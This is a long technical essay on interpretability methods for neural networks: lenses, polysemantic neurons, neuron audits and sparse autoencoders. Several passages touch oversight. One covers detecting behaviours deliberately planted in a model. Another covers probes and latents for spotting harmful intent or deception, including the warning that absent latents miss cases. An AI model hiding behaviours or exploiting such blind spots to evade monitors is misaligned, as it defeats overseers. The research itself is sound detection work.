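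In real models, too, the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarises results by Belrose and colleagues, who found that the lens is biased towards certain tokens and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a tuned lens, with one correction per layer, to make its readout match the model's final output as closely as possible. But if the model needs an intermediate step to answer a question, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer in the layers where we want to see the step.

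The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures what a small change to the stream does to later outputs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues define a matrix for each layer:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)} \text{ over all pairs with } t' \ge t$$

The derivative describes how a small change at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ shifts $h_L$, the stream after the last layer, at the same or a later position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand prompts, then read an activation with

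$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. For a single neuron, the token scores are $W_U J_\ell\, w_{\text{out}}$ before any normalisation. In the two-dimensional example, $J_\ell$ sends $(0, 1)$ to $(0.9, 0.2)$, and the lens that uses $J_\ell$ correctly gives "Paris". Fitting the matrices takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream, but it only has to be done once per model. After that, each reading needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

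Averaging is also the method's main weakness. If a vector raises the logit of "Paris" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero, and the lens misses a neuron that may matter in all of them. The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Barez and colleagues estimate that it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is least useful for neurons in the early layers.

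Some of the noise is avoidable. In an October 2026 update from Anthropic, Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain that the original average gives equal weight to every position, including some with very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each cluster, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. They fit the weights on questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", where the lens should show "heart". The lens therefore depends partly on people's ideas of what a good readout looks like.

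It does seem to help on problems unlike those questions. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in a 4-billion-parameter model and tried to find them in the directions that training had changed most. In all 12 settings, the J++ lens ranked a word naming the behaviour higher than the logit lens did. The ordinary J-lens usually did better than the logit lens within single layers, but rarely when they combined the layers, because it promoted the same irrelevant tokens in many layers.

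### Why the field moved away from neurons

A well-known polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied in 2020. The images optimised to excite it and the photographs that excited it most included both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that seemed to show where such neurons come from. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects only cars, responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several neurons that mainly seemed to detect dogs. Since the network already had a neuron just for cars, the mixing didn't look like a failure to separate cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues proposed that the network spreads the signal this way to save neurons, and that later layers can recover it because cars and dogs rarely appear together.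 This was the original example of superposition, two years before *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that a small network could learn to do something similar.

Neurons in language models didn't seem much easier to interpret. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a rater score the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability, out of 14. The median neuron scored 0. Cammarata explains that this score means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

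There were attempts to make neurons more interpretable by changing the architecture. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

This makes the neurons of a layer compete. If four neurons have inputs $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, their outputs are about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$, so the strong neuron keeps almost all of its value. With inputs $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, a vector of the same length, every output is 0.5. A feature spread across many neurons therefore loses most of its strength, which should push the model towards giving each feature its own neuron.

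In blinded tests, SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. But SoLU on its own made the model perform worse, and Elhage and colleagues had to add a normalisation step after it to recover the lost performance. That step can amplify small activations again, and they found signs that this let the model carry features spread over many neurons. SoLU therefore made some neurons easier to interpret but may have hidden other features more deeply.

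*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), by Gurnee and colleagues, showed that whether a single neuron can serve as a unit depends on the layer. They trained probes to detect more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and limited each probe to $k$ neurons. If a probe does well with $k = 1$, one neuron carries most of the information about the feature, but if it needs several neurons, the feature is distributed across them.

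In early layers, features such as particular word combinations were often spread over several neurons, each of which also responded to other things. In middle layers, some broader properties of the context, such as whether the text is in French, seemed to have dedicated neurons. This is roughly the opposite of InceptionV1, where the early layers were clear and the late ones confusing. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every feature. A probe tests only for features that someone has already thought of, so a neuron can identify French perfectly on the test data and still represent another feature that nobody tested for.

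There is also evidence against using neurons as units that doesn't depend on counting each neuron's meanings. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components explained the network more completely and were easier for people to understand. The result is for one old network, but many arguments about neurons lack such a direct comparison with an alternative.

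### The InceptionV1 cases, read again

Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the original examples, now thinks that they misread both. The Chinese technology outlet Leiphone summarizes the new argument in detail in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*.

The new reading is that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. The original researchers had relied on optimised images, and the training data contains so many photographs of cats and dogs that the optimisation tends to add whiskers and fur whether or not they excite the neuron. Cammarata constrained the optimisation to stay close to the activations that real photographs produce, and looked at what inhibits the neuron as well as what excites it.

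The label "V shape" explains more than "cats and cars" because it also covers flames and water jets, but it may still describe the neuron poorly. A good test would be the blind labelling that Cammarata used on the curve detector in 2020.

The dog neurons turned out to respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, which include cars seen from the front. Cammarata's team checked this by tracing gradients through the circuit and ablating parts of it, and found that the signal continues into circuits for classifying cars as well as those for classifying dogs. If the network were storing the car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron should combine them in the right proportions to recover it. Cammarata reports that none does, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This is the more important of the two reinterpretations because the original circuit was evidence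 for a mechanism, not just an odd neuron.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable in the original, but 99–100% were in the new version, so a network of that size can do the task with interpretable neurons. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. These results don't by themselves explain why the original was so hard to interpret, so Cammarata retrained that architecture too and followed its least interpretable neurons as they developed. They seemed to expand to things related to what they already responded to, rather than collect unrelated ones.

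Leiphone also describes a more extreme experiment, in which Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. They were instead interpretable, though broader than the original neurons. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors with different orientations, and two others responded to circles of all kinds.

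This is good evidence that networks can save space by merging related features, which the simplest toy models can't show because their features are independent. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because superposition helps when features are rare, and curves are common in photographs. A language model has to handle many thousands of names and phrases that almost never occur together, so sharing neurons should help much more there.

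### Auditing neurons in language models

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. About 90% of the neuron poles audited had a single main job, though often with minor offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and the other 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata explains the offshoots as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends to things related to what it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

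This 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Bills and colleagues counted GPT-2 neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict fairly accurately from a short description. Cammarata's team judged whether the activations of a pole in a much newer model belong together. Their result also depends on the threshold below which they ignore activations, and Cammarata warns against taking any single number too seriously.

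Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested related claims in ways that depend less on judgement. Cammarata and his co-authors all work at the company Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

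Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at once. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 most active and set the other 92.2% to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss were 2 nats, the model would give the correct token about 6% less probability on average. Most activations therefore contribute little to ordinary prediction, and studying only the strong ones still covers most of what the neurons do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and used neurons to trace circuits.

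Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the upstream neurons that caused them and the downstream neurons that used them. They call these groups modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for "tornado". The advantage is that two passages can count as the same case even if they look unrelated to a reader, as long as the model processes them in the same way.

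Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. That is a fairly easy test, because even a vague description separates passages about Colorado from passages about nothing in particular.
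- The judge simulated the neuron's activation token by token in the range where it is strongly active. This recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to an estimated ceiling on how much was recoverable. A description has to be much more precise to pass this test, and the missing 27% gives some idea of what the descriptions leave out.
- The judge wrote new text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This suggests that the descriptions capture the cause of the activation and not just something that tends to accompany it.

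They don't claim that every neuron has one meaning, and they found some that are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, sampled cases and used the J-lens to interpret neurons' output vectors. In at most about 1% of cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This result is compatible with a lot of polysemanticity on the input side, because a neuron like the one for "John" can fire on unrelated topics and still make a single contribution. The J-lens could also miss a second concept that no single token names, which would make 1% an underestimate.

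Shone and Dunlap tested two other objections to using neurons as units. One is that neurons can't be compared across layers if layers represent information in different ways. They found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when they moved it to another layer. This seems to conflict with Belrose's finding that hidden states differ more between layers that are further apart. Both findings could be true, since the overall distribution of activations can change a lot while individual vectors keep their effects.

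The remaining objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also use neurons' output vectors for steering in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

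### How many neurons, and on which text?

Cammarata's essay spread widely, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article that collected reactions to it. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, one that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

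The November studies, which came after these comments, supply measurements that address part of Potts's complaint but not Hilton's. A model can have a million readable neurons without anyone knowing how they work together to plan an answer, just as a programmer can know what every variable means without understanding the program.

To estimate how many neurons someone would have to follow, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token when its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total.

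| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. The same data can therefore support both the claim that sparsity increases and the claim that explanations get longer. The number is more relevant than the share for explaining a particular prediction, and 286,000 neurons is far too many to read. Part of the increase may come from the test itself, because larger models have a lower loss, which makes 2.9% of it a smaller absolute amount and a stricter limit.

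inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept leaves something out. They hadn't touched the shared expert. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, although ranking all of them together brings the share needed down to 12%.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly medical text, even an unselective neuron in that expert will seem to be about medicine. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not hold for the model Tigges and colleagues used, because its router depends much less on what the token is.

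All these figures also depend on the text used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected cases, so results on ordinary documents may not transfer to them. The post suggests trying other texts, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It also proposes a useful minimum standard, that we should learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from reading the prompt. The post gives a reason to test the descriptions more widely, but it contains no experiments and so no evidence that they fail.

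### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these disputes are factual and can be tested. Anyone with InceptionV1's weights can check whether some later neuron recovers the car from the supposed dog neurons. Researchers can measure how many neurons a model needs per token once they agree on which neurons to count and how much loss to allow. They can also test whether descriptions still predict activations on jailbreaks.

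Other disputes are about what counts as one concept. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually broccoli. Cammarata would call this one concept with branches, because each step makes sense. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic. They could agree about every activation and still disagree about the label. The "John" neuron similarly has two meanings if we count by its inputs and one if we count by its output. The claim that 90% of poles have one main job also depends partly on how concepts are counted, so inneratom-ai's planned labelling study will have to set a counting rule before it can test the claim.

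The choice of rule isn't arbitrary, though. If later layers respond the same way to a V-shaped cat face and a V-shaped car, "V shape" is the right unit for explaining the network. Otherwise, an explanation has to distinguish the two, however natural the broader category seems. A broad label also has to be useful for predicting the neuron's next activation. "Things connected to a yellow field" would be little use for that, even though it could fit nearly any list of examples after the fact. The simulation result of Tigges and colleagues is therefore better evidence for neurons than the 90% figure, even though 73% is the lower number.

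Readable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition either, since a feature can be spread over many neurons even if each one makes sense on its own. Cammarata accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

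## Learning a dictionary of features for a middle layer

A feature that a model spreads over many neurons can still be a single direction in the layer's activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to find such directions. It learns a long list of them, the dictionary, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries. It needs no labels, so researchers don't have to guess beforehand which features the model has. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) and Cunningham and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023) used SAEs to extract features from language models.

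Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models whose neurons were monosemantic from the start. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with a different correct token. If the neuron turns on only in context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron turns on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so training favours it. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations after training.

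### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes an activation $f_i$ for each latent, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions $d_i$, weighted by those activations:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, and the vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the biases $b_i$ and $c$ are learned. Training minimises the average over many activations of

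$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes most latents to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Templeton and colleagues include the length $\lVert d_i\rVert$ because an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and direction vectors long.

We can decompose the earlier example by hand. In a layer with two neurons, "queens" had the activation $(1.0,\ 2.0)$. Let the dictionary have three latents: plural $(0.8,\ 0.6)$, female $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$ and male $(0.6,\ -0.8)$. Male needs its own latent because ReLU doesn't allow a negative amount of female. Let the encoder use the same directions, with every $b_i = -0.1$ and $c = 0$:

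- plural: $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.6 \times 2.0 - 0.1 = 1.9$
- female: $-0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 2.0 - 0.1 = 0.9$
- male: $0.6 \times 1.0 - 0.8 \times 2.0 - 0.1 = -1.1$, which ReLU turns into 0

The reconstruction is $1.9 \times (0.8, 0.6) + 0.9 \times (-0.6, 0.8) = (0.98,\ 1.86)$, and the squared error is 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is $0.2 \times 2.8 = 0.56$ and the total loss is 0.58. Setting the biases to zero would make the reconstruction exact, but the penalty, and therefore the total loss, would be 0.6. The loss is lower when the activations are slightly too small, so an L1 penalty systematically shrinks them.

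### Site, width and activation rule

Newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage by changing the rule that decides which latents are active. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and lets any value above it through unchanged. BatchTopK picks the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so that some tokens can have more active latents than others. For "queens", with no biases in the last three rows, the rules give:

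| Rule | Plural | Female | Male | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, $k$ is too small, so the SAE drops a real feature. If $k$ is too large, the latents no longer have to match anything in particular, so they are of little use. Nobody knows the right $k$ for a real model.

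The researcher also chooses where to put the SAE. An SAE trained on an MLP layer's neurons decomposes what that layer computes, while one trained on the residual stream decomposes everything the model has added to the stream so far. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet to save compute, to look for abstract features, and to avoid splitting up features that several layers produce jointly.

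The last choice is the width, or number of latents. Training compute grows with the width times the number of training steps. A wider dictionary can hold rarer concepts, but it also divides common ones more finely.

### A one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

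One latent responds to Arabic script, which is easy to check because Arabic characters have their own range of codes. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. No neuron in the model behaves like this latent. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to its direction, and the neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent also raises the scores of Arabic characters in the output, which is an independent check because the SAE was trained without information about what the model did with the activations.

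Arabic script was a favourable case, chosen because it is easy to test. The blind rating is better evidence about typical latents. The rater scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. Only one person did the rating, but the gap is very large.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

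Researchers did not know whether this would work on a production model. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average.

Some latents represent abstract concepts. One responds to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. It also responds to division by zero and to calling a function with the wrong kind of input, so "error in code" describes it better than "typo". Another responds to functions that perform addition, including one that does so only by calling another function. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

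To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the descriptions of four latents matched the text at about 1,000 activations of each, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the descriptions consistently, and weak ones matched less often. The Golden Gate latent, for example, responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They found it much harder to test whether a latent responds every time its concept appears. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the Golden Gate latent had the highest average activation of any latent in each language.

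They had picked those four latents for being easy to describe, but even in a random sample of 100 latents and 100 neurons, Claude's descriptions predicted the latents' activations significantly better than the neurons'. For 82% of the latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3, so most latents weren't just copies of neurons. The 2026 work on neurons somewhat weakens the result about descriptions, because a neuron's poor score may reflect a poor description, but it doesn't affect the correlation result.

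### What the dictionary leaves out

The three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of Sonnet's activations. Researchers often report instead how much of the model's performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. By this measure, the 4,096-latent dictionary for the one-layer model recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to the loss, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

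*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that such percentages make SAEs look much better than they are. In an example from its discussion, a model has a loss of 2, inserting the SAE raises it to 3, and deleting the whole residual stream raises it to 13. The SAE has then "recovered" 91% of the loss, but a rise from 2 to 3 means that the model gives the correct token only about 37% as much probability as before. Bushnaq prefers to measure how much compute it would take to train an equally good model. By this measure, the best result he knew of was OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, which had 16 million latents. Inserting it at just one layer left the model performing like one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. This is a rough extrapolation, but it gives a better idea of how much a dictionary misses than the percentage of loss recovered.

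A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the latents are right. *StefanHex's Shortform* describes replacing each activation with the centre of the nearest cluster, a method that doesn't represent activations as sums of features. This explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same point on artificial data. They generated vectors with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly the right width and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a nested design) found almost none, despite explaining about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained 71%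 of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The features in this test were independent of one another, unlike real ones, but the results show that SAEs can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

Rare concepts are also missing from Sonnet's dictionaries. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency in the training data reached roughly one divided by the number of working latents. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion working latents to be likely to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

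Many latents are dead, meaning they are never active. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of latents were dead in the 1-million SAE, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one, which left the largest with only about 12 million working latents. This looks like the most fixable of the failures. Bricken and colleagues already reset dead latents during training so that they pointed towards activations the SAE reconstructed badly. In the SAEs Korznikov and colleagues trained, only 0.1% of latents were dead, though each SAE had fewer than 140,000 latents.

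### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

A wider dictionary adds concepts and also splits a narrower one's latents into more specific ones. Sonnet's smallest SAE has one latent for San Francisco, the next has two, and the largest has eleven finer-grained ones. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 latents has one for base64. A dictionary of 4,096 has three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text.

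This splitting can be informative. The researchers asked why there were three latents and discovered that the model distinguished kinds of base64. But splitting also means we can't count latents to find out how many features the model has. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of fine-grained features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. Latents also merge as the dictionary grows, however, so the splits don't form a neat tree.

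Absorption is more damaging, because it makes a latent's apparent meaning wrong in particular cases. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" with two perpendicular directions of length 1. On "short", both features are present, so an SAE with one latent for each incurs a penalty of $\lambda \times 2$. It could instead point the "short" latent along the sum of the two directions and leave the "starts with S" latent inactive on this word. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty falls to $\lambda \times \sqrt 2 \approx 1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" latent still seems to mean that, but it now has an unexpected exception. TopK also encourages absorption, because one active latent can now reconstruct what previously took two.

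Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem, tested for it using first letters and found it in hundreds of SAEs. Changing the width or sparsity didn't remove it. The Arabic latent may be an early example. It was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic latent was active on exactly those instances.

Dictionaries also depend on the random starting point of training. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same data from the same layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents were shared between different seeds. TopK was less stable than ReLU with an L1 penalty, even though TopK did best on the artificial data. Bricken and colleagues had a more encouraging result from two separately trained copies of their one-layer model. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other copy, compared with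 0.46 for neurons. So some latents recur, and recurrence is a useful test for any particular latent, but a single training run doesn't give a definitive list of a model's features.

### Plausible latents from random weights

If latents describe what a model has learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should produce latents that can't be interpreted. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs, and had a language model describe 100 latents from each. They scored each description by whether a language model could use it to tell tokens correctly marked as activating the latent from tokens marked incorrectly.

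In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores did fall to near chance when every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, so the method doesn't give high scores to everything. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is itself made of sparse parts and that random layers preserve or even sharpen this structure, so a latent for the word "file" can appear without training the model. They did find a difference in later layers, where latents in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found mostly single-token latents after shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The scores therefore show that people can describe a latent, which is a much weaker claim than that the model computes with it.

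Korznikov and colleagues kept the real model and instead fixed either the SAE's decoder directions or its encoder directions at random values. They trained the rest of the SAE, mostly on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing test uses the single best latent to detect a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. The editing test checks whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city without changing others.

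| Test | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The probing result is bad for SAEs. With 73,728 latents to choose from, at least one will probably track any given common concept by chance. On the other two tests, training clearly helps. The paper's main claim is that its baselines match trained SAEs, scoring for example 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. This claim depends largely on a third version, whose decoder directions could move as long as their cosine similarity with the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. That restriction is loose, because a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in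 this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. I would call this version partly trained rather than random, and the frozen versions are the fairer test.

### Against probes and against neurons

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with linear probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe fitted to labelled examples did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts that weren't in its training data. A detector limited to about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team concluded that SAEs should have lower priority in its research.

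A reasonable defence of SAEs is that a probe gets labels for exactly the concept it has to find, while an SAE gets none, so even a perfect dictionary might lose if "harmful intent" isn't one of the model's own features. The team answered that a complete and clean decomposition should have done better. I think the result settles the question for monitoring a concept you can already name and label, where a probe takes fewer resources and works better. It is little evidence about finding concepts nobody thought to look for, since you can't train a probe without knowing what to label.

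The best evidence on whether people find dictionary directions easier to understand than neurons comes from image classifiers. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people online for *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary direction and nine that didn't, and had to pick which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time.

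In the first experiment, on the classifier ResNet50, people were right 83.5% of the time for dictionary directions and 78.8% for neurons. Some trials were too easy because people could see, for example, that only one of the two sets was all monkeys. When Colin and colleagues matched the categories in the two sets, the gap grew, with people right 85.1% of the time for dictionary directions and 76.2% for neurons. In a second network, VGG16, the scores were 81.5% for dictionary directions and 77.1% for neurons. The advantage of dictionary directions increased with depth in both networks.

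The difference is real but modest, and people did fairly well with neurons too. The study used matrix factorisation rather than an SAE, and it built each small dictionary from the 300 images that activated one neuron most strongly. It shows that splitting up a neuron's strongest responses makes them easier to recognise, but we can't infer from it how a dictionary for a whole layer of a language model would compare.

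### Repairs

The disappointing results led people to evaluate SAEs on more than reconstruction. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, compares over 200 SAEs on eight measures, including absorption and probing. Its main finding was that SAEs with better scores on the usual measures are often no more useful.

Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once, so that the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group has to, and so on. A broad latent such as "starts with S" then still has to activate on "short", because the smaller dictionary has no separate latent for that word. These SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than others but separate concepts considerably better on SAEBench. But they were also among the designs that missed over 90% of the features in the artificial data.

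Another repair addresses the large number of active latents. Anthropic still uses SAEs to investigate worrying behaviour in its models, but even a short conversation produces thousands of activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In a June 2026 update, Der, Kamath and Thompson describe an SAE trained on the residual stream averaged over a whole conversation turn. In their example, a model wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest latent was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

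Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the averaged latents as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. Averaging loses specific words, so these latents were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, at 74% compared with 95% for the other set. They seem better suited to finding what went wrong in a long transcript than to finding which token caused it.

### What an active latent is evidence of

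A strongly active latent is good evidence that its concept is present in the text, if someone has checked a sample of its activations from weak to strong. Weak activations are much less reliable, as the Arabic latent's fall from 98% to 25% shows.

A latent's failure to activate is poor evidence that the concept is absent. Another latent may have absorbed that case, or the dictionary may have no latent for the concept. The model can also represent a concept by combining features. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Anyone who uses a latent to detect deception, for example, should therefore worry more about missed cases than about false positives.

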